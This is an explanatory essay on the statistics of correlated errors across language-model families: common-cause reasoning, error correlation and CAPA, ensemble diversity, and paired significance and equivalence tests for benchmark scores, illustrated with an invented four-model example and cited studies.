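# Equal error rates across model families as evidence of a shared training cause

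## What equal scores show, and the argument for a shared training cause

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and models from competing companies often finish close together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a survey of the field, says that the gap between the top models is shrinking and that the best American and Chinese models are almost level. A score that models from several companies approach but none clearly passes is a shared ceiling. Some researchers attribute such ceilings to companies training their models in much the same way. Equal scores alone are weak evidence for this explanation, though it may be true in a given case. The inference needs five premises, any of which can be false.

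An invented data set helps to keep the premises apart. Four models, A, B, C and D, answer the same 500 questions, or items. Each comes from a different model family, meaning a group of models from one developer or lineage that share data, design or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The test has an answer key, which holds the reference answers, and a grader, which compares each output with the key and may be a program, a person or another model. The grader marks every one of the four models wrong on 100 items, so each has an error rate of 20% and a score of 80%. Any two of them share 40 missed items. All four share 20, and no item is missed by exactly three. These figures settle the rest of the table:

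| Models that miss the item | Number of items |
|---|---|
| None | 280 |
| Exactly one | 80 (20 for each model) |
| Exactly two | 120 (20 for each pair) |
| Exactly three | 0 |
| All four | 20 |

Models with the same error rate can have very different error profiles, meaning the items they miss and the wrong answers they give. A and B would both score 80% whether they missed the same 100 items or 100 items each with none in common. Equal error rates guarantee some overlap only when each model misses more than half the test. If two models each miss 60% of the items, for example, their misses must overlap on at least 20% of the test.

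Real models with similar scores differ a good deal in this respect. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Pairs with comparable accuracy gave different answers on 16–66% of the items, and among models above 60% accuracy the range was still 16–38%. Every model received the same prompts and decoding had no randomness, so noise between runs does not explain the differences. A and B would fall within the narrower range. Each misses 60 items that the other gets right, so their answers must differ on 120 items, or 24%. The figure rises to 32% if they also give different wrong answers on all 40 items they both miss.

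### The argument in five premises

The cause usually proposed is the training objective, the quantity that training makes a model maximise or minimise. In the first and longest stage of a language model's training, this is normally a penalty for giving a low probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In later stages it may be a reward based on human ratings. To conclude from four scores of 80% that such an objective sets the limit, one has to accept all of the following.

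1. The true error rates are equal. A score on 500 items is only an estimate, and models whose real rates lie a few points apart can land on 100 misses each by luck.
2. The grading is sound. If the answer key is wrong on an item, every model that answers correctly loses the mark. A faulty grader or a badly chosen prompt can also hold down several models at once.
3. The task does not itself impose the limit. Some questions are ambiguous or lack the information needed to answer them, and others may be too hard for any available method.
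4. The families share a training factor. The rival here is a coincidence of separate causes: A might lose its 100 items to weak arithmetic and B to thin knowledge of law.
5. That factor, and no other shared one, sets the rate. Model families also have training text, network design and tuning practices in common, and some developers train on the output of other companies' models.

In practice, wrong answer keys can make models appear to share errors. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance? (2026)*, a GPT model and a Gemini model judged whether summaries contained claims that the source text did not support. Human adjudicators reviewed the cases where the two models agreed with each other but not with the data set's label. They sided with the models in 71% of those cases on one data set and 87% on another, so most of the apparent shared errors were mistakes in the key.

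The prompt can similarly distort scores. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models, from families including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, on 1,485 benchmark problems. On 115 of the problems, large models did worse than small ones. When Hakim asked four large models to keep their answers short, their accuracy on these problems rose by 26 percentage points. The models' tendency to give long answers may well come from training, but their low scores did not reflect the limit of what they had learned.

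Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, report a ceiling that bears on premises 4 and 5. In their study, 47 people rated the answers of ten models to 62 open questions, each against one expert reference answer. Eight models deviated from the reference by between 77.6% and 80.5%, and their deviations across questions had an average correlation of 0.90. The paper offers shared training, a limit of the method and diminishing returns as possible explanations. The other two models, Claude at 47.0% and Gemini at 49.4%, count against the simplest version of the shared-training explanation. Anthropic and Google also train on web text and tune with human feedback, so a factor common to all ten models cannot explain why eight of them stopped where they did. The eight results also come from at most seven distinct underlying models, because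 ChatGPT and Copilot both ran GPT-5.2.

### Reichenbach's common cause principle

Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time* gives the standard philosophical formulation of the step from shared failures to a shared cause: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause" (quoted in Hofer-Szabó, *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*). In Reichenbach's example, two lamps in a room go out at the same moment, and people look for a blown fuse rather than assume that both bulbs happened to burn out together.

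The precise version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives it, concerns two events that occur together more often than their separate probabilities predict. If neither event causes the other, then there is an earlier factor C that makes each of them more likely and that accounts for the correlation. Accounting for it means that once C is held fixed, the two events are independent. For the failures of models A and B:

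P(A fails and B fails | C) = P(A fails | C) × P(B fails | C)

The same equation must hold when C is absent. Philosophers say that C "screens off" one failure from the other.

Reichenbach's theatre troupe illustrates this. The leading man and the leading lady eat together, and on 10% of nights the food is tainted. Each falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. Once we know whether the food was tainted, learning that the man is ill doesn't change the probability that the lady is. A single night when both are ill is weaker evidence of a shared cause than the pattern over many nights. The probability that the food was tainted on such a night is about 88%, so sometimes both are ill for unconnected reasons.

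The running example meets the starting condition. A and B each fail on 20% of items. If their failures were independent, both models would fail on 4% of items, or 20, but both fail on 40. Neither model's failures cause the other's, provided neither model was trained on the other's answers. So the principle points to a common cause.

The common cause principle gives a reason to look for a shared cause here because the models' errors overlap. The equal scores play no part in the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of British fish and chips and Japanese tempura, which both descend from a Moorish recipe for battered fish. The dishes share an origin, but the principle does not apply to them because their resemblance involves no probabilities and therefore no correlation. Four scores of 80% are a resemblance of the same kind. If A, B, C and D had each missed 100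 items with no overlap, their scores would still have been equal, but the principle would have given no reason to look for a common cause.

Where the failures do overlap, the harder task is to find out what C is. Suppose that 100 of the 500 items have some feature on which each model fails with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and that on the remaining 400 items each fails with probability 0.1. Each model then misses 60 + 40 = 100 items, and any two share 36 + 4 = 40, exactly as in the example. The feature might be an unreliable entry in the answer key. It might be a hard topic, or a falsehood that web pages often repeat. The arithmetic is the same in every case, and only the last of these has anything to do with training. (The fit covers pairs only. The same probabilities lead one to expect about 13 items missed by all four models and 36 missed by exactly three, where the example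 has 20 and none, so a single feature of this kind cannot produce the whole table.)

Treating the training objective as C raises a further difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* lists the condition that the probability of C must lie strictly between 0 and 1. The probabilities in the example run over items, so C has to be present for some items and absent for others. "Trained to predict the next token" is true of all four models on all 500 items, so it cannot separate the items they miss from the items they get right. A supporter of the training explanation therefore has to restate it as a claim about items, for instance that the models fail where a common wrong statement is more probable in web text than the correct one. That claim can be tested, and it already involves the training text as well as the objective.

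Several common causes may also act together. If hard questions and errors in the answer key both contribute, holding difficulty constant still leaves the correlation that the key errors produce, so finding one cause doesn't rule out others. A factor can also satisfy the formula without being a cause. Question length, for example, might happen to pick out the 100 troublesome items without making any model fail. The philosopher Elliott Sober and others dispute the principle itself. Sober objects that two quantities can rise together over time without a common cause.

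### Four models and 300 writing systems

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) makes the full argument from shared errors to shared training text. Fukui asked four models ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether the script runs from right to left, whether it uses diacritics (marks added to letters), and whether it had a religious use. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all small or ageing by late 2026. Each received the same 3,000 prompts, with no worked examples. The answer key was a database of scripts that Fukui had built for an earlier paper.

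The models scored 74.5%, 79.4%, 81.5% and 81.2%. All four were wrong on 172 items. If their errors were independent, there would be about five such items at those rates. In 137 of the 172, the models said a script had a feature that it lacks according to the answer key, and 75 of these concerned religious use. Fukui stresses that the models gave the same wrong answer, but models that get a yes-or-no question wrong must all give the same answer.

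Fukui also looked at which of the ten features the models misjudge. For each feature, he took a model's rate of false "yes" answers and subtracted the rate expected from a model that ignored which script it was asked about. He did the same for false "no" answers. These differences correlate across the ten features at 0.85 or higher for every pair of models. Accuracy on individual scripts correlates much less, at 0.37 to 0.58.

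Fukui argues that if the errors came from one company's design choices, different models would lean in different directions, but they lean the same way. He says the four families differ "in essentially every respect except one", which is that all of them learn from the same web. He concludes that the bias comes from this shared text. In his explanation, web pages dwell on the sacred role of a few well-known non-Western scripts, and the models extend the pattern to scripts they know less about. This mechanism is plausible, but Fukui infers it from the errors rather than from a count of what web pages say about these scripts.

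The argument does not depend on equal error rates, and the scores in fact span seven points. Its weakest premise is the accuracy of the answer key. Fukui's *A molecular clock for writing systems* (2026), which introduced the database, reports that Claude helped to code it and that two human coders checked a sample of 40 scripts, with high agreement. Claude's involvement did not visibly favour it, since it scored lowest of the four models. Still, some of the published "errors" look like correct answers. The key lists Arabic and Japanese hiragana as scripts without diacritics, although Arabic can mark short vowels above and below the letters and hiragana marks voiced consonants with two small strokes. It also codes Proto-Sinaitic, an early ancestor of the alphabet, as having no pictographic origin, although the introduction to the database paper traces the letter A back to an ox head.

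Fukui concedes that the coding of religious use is open to dispute. Without that feature, all four models are still wrong on 97 items, and the deviations still correlate at about 0.87 for false "yes" answers and 0.94 for false "no" answers. This check is useful, but it keeps the questions about diacritics and pictographic origin, which together account for 38% of those 97 items. Fukui calls for specialists to recode the features on which the errors concentrate.

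The correlations may also be inflated because Fukui computed ten expected error rates from the answer key and subtracted the same ten numbers from every model's results. This would tend to make the four models' deviations correlate even if their error rates were unrelated. Fukui reports that the raw error rates agree less well than the deviations. He attributes this to differences in how common the features are, but it would also happen if the subtraction had created part of the agreement.

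The study also doesn't control for difficulty. Many of the 300 scripts are obscure, and the sources on some are thin or contradictory. Typologists answering the same 3,000 questions from memory might miss many of the same items. Without that comparison, the 172 shared errors could partly reflect how hard the questions are for anyone.

Finally, the four families share more than web text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known, and found that the models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Spiro lists overlapping training data, tuning on human feedback and the networks' common transformer design as possible reasons, but does not try to separate them. Part of the 0.77 comes from defining an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Any two models' errors on a question include the same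 outcome, so the errors of two models that answered 50% to every question would correlate perfectly.

The correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74 on Spiro's forecasts and 0.12 on the open questions that Aledhari and colleagues used. The model versions and measures differ, so these numbers are not strictly comparable. But in both cases, the two companies trained their models on web text and tuned them with human feedback. If those common factors were enough to determine how much two models' errors overlap, we would expect a smaller gap.

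## Measuring whether models fail on the same questions

Studies of correlated failure report three findings that are easy to confuse: two models have equal error rates, they fail on the same items more often than expected from those rates, or they give the same wrong answer when both fail. Equal error rates alone are weak evidence of a common cause, so stronger evidence must come from shared items or shared wrong answers. These two kinds of overlap have different measures and different chance baselines.

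### Shared misses between two models

Models A and B share 40 misses, twice the 20 expected if their errors were independent. The expected number comes from a null model, a statistical description of how often models would fail together if only specified factors linked them. Here those factors are the two models' error rates.

"Twice the expected overlap" is hard to compare across tests, because the largest possible ratio depends on the error rates. Two models that each miss 60% of a test would share 36% of it by chance and can share at most 60%, so their overlap can never double. Researchers therefore often report the error correlation, which is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two models' marks, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the identity that connects it to joint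 failure:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the error correlation. For A and B, the equation becomes 0.08 = 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so ρ = 0.25. A and B each missed 100 items, so they could have shared anywhere from 0 to 100 misses, which corresponds to correlations from −0.25 to 1.

A lower correlation doesn't guarantee fewer joint failures. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge claims as true or false, using simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. They then counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the joint rate was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second type, the correlation was 0.42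 within families and 0.35 across them, but the joint rate was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. This can happen because, by the identity, the joint rate also depends on how often each model fails. Two models that each fail on 30% of items, with no correlation, fail together on 9% of them, more than A and B do.

Error consistency is a close relative of error correlation. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on it. It starts from the share of items on which two models get the same mark, whether both are right or both are wrong:

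error consistency = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

A and B are both wrong on 40 items and both right on 340, so they get the same mark on 76% of the test. If their errors were independent, the expected figure would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Their error consistency is therefore 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25, which equals their error correlation because they have the same error rate. When the error rates differ, the two measures can differ too. Neither can then reach 1, because the weaker model must miss some items that the stronger one gets right.

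### The same wrong answer

Error correlation and error consistency depend only on whether each answer is right or wrong. If models A and B missed the same 100 items but gave different wrong answers on every one, both measures would still equal 1.

Suppose each question on the invented test has four options, and A and B choose the same wrong option on 24 of the 40 questions they both miss, an agreement rate of 60%. If each model picked at random among the three wrong options, they would agree on about a third of those questions, or about 13.

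However, models do not choose wrong answers at random, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some models favour particular positions in the list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounts for position preferences by shuffling answer labels while preserving how often each model gives each wrong answer. The matches that remain after shuffling form the baseline. The test used only 46 graduate-level science questions, and at least one comparison between two models, based on 12 questions that both got wrong, was not statistically significant.

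Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjust for tempting options instead. They tested 38 models on ten families of benchmarks and first split the rate of shared wrong answers into two factors. At least one of models A and B is wrong on 160 items. Both are wrong on 40 of these (25%), and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the 40. Multiplying the two percentages gives 15%, or 24 of the 160 items. The split shows whether a high rate comes from missing the same items or from choosing the same wrong answers.

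The chance baseline for each pair of models is based on how often wrong answers from the other 36 models coincide on each question. This suits the study's purpose of testing whether two particular models resemble each other more than models in general do. But it removes too much agreement if the aim is to find a cause common to every family. If training led all 38 models to the same popular falsehood, the other 36 would give that answer too, so the expected agreement would be high and the pair would show little agreement beyond it. The random-choice baseline removes too little, because it counts agreement on any tempting wrong answer as evidence that the models are alike.

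Goel and colleagues combine shared marks and shared answers in one number, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It has the same form as error consistency:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs = average over items of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

In the second line, p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give option o, and the sum runs over an item's options. In the third line, p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities the models give the correct option, and k is the number of options. The last factor spreads a model's remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. If only the chosen answers are available, the chosen option gets probability 1 and the others get 0.

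A and B give the same answer on 340 + 24 = 364 items, so c_obs is 0.728. The chance term is 0.64 + 0.04 × 1/3 = 0.653, which makes CAPA 0.22. CAPA would be 0.31 if they had given the same wrong answer on all 40 items they both missed, and 0.08 if they had never given the same wrong answer. It would still be positive in the second case because both models are right on 340 items, and only 320 would be expected if their errors were independent. A positive CAPA is therefore not enough to show that two models make the same mistakes.

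CAPA uses probabilities, so it can rise simply because models become more confident. A model that always spreads its probability evenly over the options has a CAPA of 0 with an exact copy of itself, while a confident model and its copy score close to 1.

### Three models or more

Pairwise measures don't settle how often a whole group fails together. Take three models that are each wrong half the time, and suppose that the errors of every pair are exactly independent. On a test of 400 items, each model then misses 200 and each pair shares 100. All three of the following tables of results fit that description:

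| Models that miss the item | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| Exactly two | 300 | 150 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The all-wrong rate, the share of items that every model in the group misses, is 0 in case 1, 1/8 in case 2 and 1/4 in case 3, even though every pairwise correlation is zero in all three cases. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states the general result, a classical fact of probability, that for three or more models the individual error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine the all-wrong rate.

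In the running example, all four models miss 20 items, an all-wrong rate of 4%. If the models failed independently, the expected rate would be 0.2⁴ = 0.16%, or less than one item. But when four models miss 100 items each and every pair shares 40 misses, the all-wrong count can be anywhere from 0 to 40, depending on what links the failures. The earlier account, with 100 troublesome items, predicts about 13. Chen describes a mechanism in which all the models fail together on a fraction of items and independently on the rest. When this mechanism is fitted to the same error rates and pairwise overlap, the models fail together on 5.9% of items and each fails on 15% of the others, which gives about 30 all-wrong items. Both accounts give a pairwise correlation of 0.25.

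The all-wrong rate limits how accurate a group of models can be. Chen points out that any system whose output is one of its members' answers, such as a vote or a program that picks a model for each question, must fail when every member fails. For A, B, C and D the limit is 96%, compared with the 80% that each model scores alone.

Any item that no model can answer correctly must be among the 20 that all four miss, so such items account for at most 4 of each model's 20 percentage points of error. The other 16 points come from items that at least one of the other three models answers correctly. So if some common limit holds all four models at 80%, it can't consist mainly of questions that no model can answer. It would have to make each model miss about the same number of items without largely determining which ones.

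Lucky guesses can loosen this bound on a multiple-choice test. Suppose that none of the four models could answer 63 of the items, and that each guessed among four options. All four would miss about 20 of these items, as in the example, but each model would miss about 47, which is more than 9 points of error. But guessing would also produce about 27 items that exactly three models miss, and the example has none. This check matters on real tests because Chen found many more items that every model missed after removing the answer options from the same science questions.

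### Overlap across hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on shared wrong answers. The researchers used existing results for 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and for 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford benchmark collection. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

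On the Hugging Face questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time on average. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong options, they would have agreed 13% of the time, since most questions had ten options. On HELM, they agreed 60% of the time, against a random baseline of one third. Agreement exceeded the baseline for every pair of models on the Hugging Face questions and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

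Some of the overlap is easy to explain. Two Llama models, one of which Meta built from a text-only relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the HELM questions they both missed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Agreement that close suggests shared weights or training data, so developer names don't reliably show which models belong to separate families.

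Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to see which features of a pair go with more agreement. For the two sets of questions, the outcome was agreement when both models were wrong. For the résumés, it was the correlation between the models' deviations from human ratings. The last row of this table adds up the regression's three accuracy terms for a pair in which each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average:

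| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | not included | not included |
| Both models more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |

The features in the regressions explain 34%, 61% and 42% of the variation. On HELM, accuracy is associated with far more extra agreement than a shared company is. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared company is associated with more extra agreement than accuracy is, and sharing both a company and an architecture is associated with an increase of 14 points. The résumé correlations have the same weakness as Spiro's forecast errors, because both models' deviations include the same human rating.

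The effect of accuracy is the most interesting result for the shared-training explanation because it holds between companies. Better training may lead models to the same misconceptions, but there are two other possible explanations. One is that the effect comes from the measure. Kim and colleagues note that it treats all wrong answers alike, although stronger models may favor those that are nearly right, and that it does not adjust for question difficulty. The other is that accurate models make fewer real errors, so mistakes in the answer key account for more of their shared misses. If 2% of a test's answer key is wrong, those mistakes can account for at most one in twenty shared misses when two models both miss the same 40% of questions, but up to two in five when they both miss the same 5%.

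*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found that every pair gave the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict. On the 160 questions that all 37 models missed, they did not generally converge on one answer. The share choosing the most popular wrong option was spread fairly evenly from about 23%, the level expected by chance, up to 100%. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong option, but in six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Near-unanimity in this analysis was therefore mostly a sign of bad questions, even though it seems like the best evidence of a shared misconception.

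Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models are more similar to each other. They took 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, sorted them by accuracy into five groups, and calculated each model's average CAPA with other developers' models in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. It also rose when they replaced the probabilities with the models' chosen answers, so growing confidence doesn't explain the increase. Error consistency rose too, but a measure of the distance between the models' full probability distributions showed no clear trend.

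They then looked at three possible explanations, in what they call a preliminary analysis.

- **Instruction tuning**, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. The rise was steeper among tuned models than among base models, which have had only the first stage of training. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may tune on similar instruction data.
- **Question difficulty.** They grouped questions by the share of models that answered them correctly. Average similarity was about the same in every group, with a slight increase for the hardest questions, and they conclude that difficulty does not account for the trend. But they averaged over all levels of capability, so the check doesn't show whether similarity still rises with capability among questions of equal difficulty.
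- **Architecture.** They compared a Falcon model that uses Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design, with a Falcon transformer and with transformers from Meta and Mistral.

They read the architecture results as a sign that network design may matter less than training data and tuning, but their figures are also consistent with a larger role for architecture. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had a CAPA of 0.042 with the Falcon transformer and 0.017 with the Falcon Mamba model. For the instruction-tuned versions, the figures were 0.173 and 0.067. In both cases, CAPA was about 60% lower with the Mamba model. This difference could have other causes, because each comparison includes only one Mamba model and the two Falcon models are not stated to have similar accuracy. CAPA also differed with tuning, and was about four times as high between the Falcon transformer and Llama after tuning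 as before it.

The newest models in that sample date from 2024. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions. All 15 models answered 95 of the questions correctly, and all 15 missed only five (1.6%). The models differed in which questions they missed, but when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

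The 87% figure needs some caution because Manrique and colleagues give no chance baseline for it and don't explain how they calculated it. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it can be high even when models don't tend to choose the same wrong answers, because a question that only one model misses counts as 100% and a question that two models miss counts as at least 50%.

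They also find that the strongest models resemble one another regardless of which company made them. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, matched Gemini's choices more consistently than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. They attribute this more to similar competence than to shared training. But their measure also counts agreement on right answers, which increases with accuracy alone. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of questions agree on at least 81% of them.

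### What averaging and voting remove

Research on ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, addresses the same problem by examining how models' errors differ. If the errors differ, combining the models should cancel some of them, and the remaining error includes the part the models share. This holds exactly for numerical predictions and squared error.

Suppose m models predict a quantity whose true value is y. Model i predicts qᵢ, and the average prediction is q̄. Write each model's error as the sum of two parts, qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y), and square it:

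(qᵢ − y)² = (qᵢ − q̄)² + 2(qᵢ − q̄)(q̄ − y) + (q̄ − y)²

Now average over the models. The middle term disappears, because the deviations from an average sum to zero. Rearranging gives

(q̄ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − y)² − average of (qᵢ − q̄)²

The squared error of an ensemble's average prediction equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity, which is their spread around the average prediction. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) credits this result to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994).

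Suppose the true value is 50 and four models predict 54, 58, 62 and 66. Their squared errors are 16, 64, 144 and 256, which average 120. The average prediction is 60, and the diversity, which is the average squared distance of the predictions from 60, is 20. The squared error of the average prediction is (60 − 50)² = 100, which equals 120 − 20.

An error common to every member doesn't affect the diversity term. Let each prediction be y + c + eᵢ, where c is the common error and eᵢ is specific to model i. The spread around the average depends only on the eᵢ. If these are independent, with mean zero and variance s², the expected squared error of the average is c² + s²/m. Adding models shrinks s²/m towards zero but doesn't change c². However, c² alone doesn't show what caused the common error. If the true value in the example were 60 and the answer key wrongly listed 50, the models would appear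 to have a common error of 10.

Wood and colleagues extend the decomposition well beyond squared error. They start from the standard division of expected error into noise, bias and variance, where bias is a model's systematic error and variance is its sensitivity to the particular data it learned from. For every measure of error that allows this division, they prove that

expected ensemble error = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

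The way an ensemble combines its members' predictions has to match the measure of error. For squared error, the match is the ordinary average. For cross-entropy, which penalises giving low probability to the correct answer, it is a normalised geometric mean of the predicted probabilities. Greater diversity always lowers the error if bias and variance stay fixed, but in practice they rarely do. In one experiment, an ensemble of small image-recognition networks was more diverse than an ensemble of larger ones but performed worse because its members were individually weaker.

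Right-or-wrong scoring, which most language-model benchmarks use, doesn't fit this scheme. Wood and colleagues prove that, under such scoring, the gap between the members' average error and the ensemble's error must depend on the correct answers, whatever rule combines the members' answers. For example, suppose two models answer "yes", one answers "no", and the ensemble takes the majority answer. If the correct answer is "yes", the average error is 1/3 and the ensemble's error is 0, so voting helps. If the correct answer is "no", the models disagree just as much, but the average error is 2/3 and the ensemble's error is 1, so voting hurts.

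Researchers have looked for a measure of diversity that would predict how well a vote performs. According to Wood and colleagues, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared many pairwise and whole-group measures by how closely each tracked the ensemble's accuracy, and found that none did better than the rest.

With an answer key, we can count the items that a majority vote gets wrong. A vote among A, B and C fails on any item that at least two of them miss. These are the 20 items that all four models miss and 60 more that exactly two of the three miss, so the vote scores 84%. It would score 89.6% if their errors were independent. The overlap in their errors removes more than half of the possible gain from voting.

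On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of the 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best single model. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together. But the vote scored nearly 10 points higher than the average model, which got about 75%. It scored lower than Gemini partly because the 14 weaker models could outvote Gemini. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so about 14 points of the vote's error can't come from a limit common to all 15 models.

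## Equal scores in small samples

The argument for a shared training cause first requires that the models' true error rates be equal. A model's true error rate is its error rate over all the questions of the same kind that the test might have included. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test questions as a random sample from a much larger set. The four scores of 80% are exact for these 500 questions, but they need error bars here because a ceiling is a claim about the task as a whole.

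For a score p on n independent items, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For model A this is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points, either way, so A's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%.

The formula gives too narrow an interval when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the simple one. If the invented test had 100 passages with five questions each, and a model always got all five right or all five wrong, the test would provide only 100 independent observations, and the interval would extend 7.8 points either way.

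### Comparing two models on the same items

If A and B had answered different sets of 500 questions, the 95% interval for the difference between their scores would extend 5.0 points either way. But they answered the same questions, and an unusually easy set raises both scores. A paired analysis removes this common luck by comparing the models item by item. Let b be the number of items that only A misses and c the number that only B misses:

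difference in error rates = (b − c)/n

standard error = √[((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²)/n]

With b and c both 60, the difference is zero and the standard error is √(0.24/500), or 2.2 points, so the interval extends 4.3 points either way. Greater overlap between two models' errors makes the comparison of their scores more precise. Here the errors correlate at 0.25, so the variance is 25% smaller than in the unpaired analysis.

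McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses the same counts. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply it to language models and explain why only b and c matter. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't show which model is better. If the models are equally accurate, each remaining item is equally likely to count against either of them, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

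(b − c)²/(b + c)

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. For A and B it is 0. Had A alone missed 71 items and B alone 49, it would have been 22²/120 = 4.03, just over the threshold. The scores would then have been 77.8% and 82.2%, so this test can barely detect a gap of 4.4 points.

Versions of the test can give conflicting results in such close cases. The exact version, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly, gives a p-value of 0.055 for 71 against 49. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions on samples of up to 100 pairs and found the exact one too conservative. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed count from the exact p-value and gives 0.046 here.

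A non-significant result does not show that two models are equal, because the sample may have been too small or too noisy to reveal a real difference (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 84 programming tasks in Roblox Studio, a tool for building video games. The top five models scored within 1.1 points of one another, at about 51%. But for a typical pair of models, a true gap had to be about 9.2 points for the paired analysis to detect it 80% of the time, and 18.3 points for the unpaired analysis. The paired test found a significant difference in 34 of the 78 possible pairs, and in 15 after correcting for multiple comparisons. The other pairs may be equal, or they may differ by several points.

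### Testing for equality within a margin

*Making 'null effects' informative* notes that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero. But a researcher can choose a margin and test whether the true difference lies within it. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual method, two one-sided tests. One test checks whether the data rule out A being better than B by at least the margin, and the other checks whether they rule out B being better than A by at least the margin. If each test uses the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

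A and B have identical scores, but the 90% interval for the difference between them extends 3.6 points either way, so they fail an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. These 500 items support, at most, the claim that the true rates lie within about 3.6 points of each other.

Researchers need to choose the equivalence margin before they see the scores, because a wide enough margin makes almost any two models equivalent. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models showed a significant difference between the two languages on McNemar's test. All four still passed an equivalence test, because the differences were at most 4.8 points and the margin was 10. Both results are correct, but readers need to know the margin to interpret "equivalent". *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) used a margin of 2 points, on the grounds that its 2,000 items could not show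 a smaller difference. Researchers testing for a shared ceiling would do better to base the margin on how far apart unrelated models usually score. Agreement within 2 points would be striking on a test where models typically span 20 points, but not on one where they span 3.

The number of items that such a test needs is approximately

n = d × ((z₁ + z₂)/m)²

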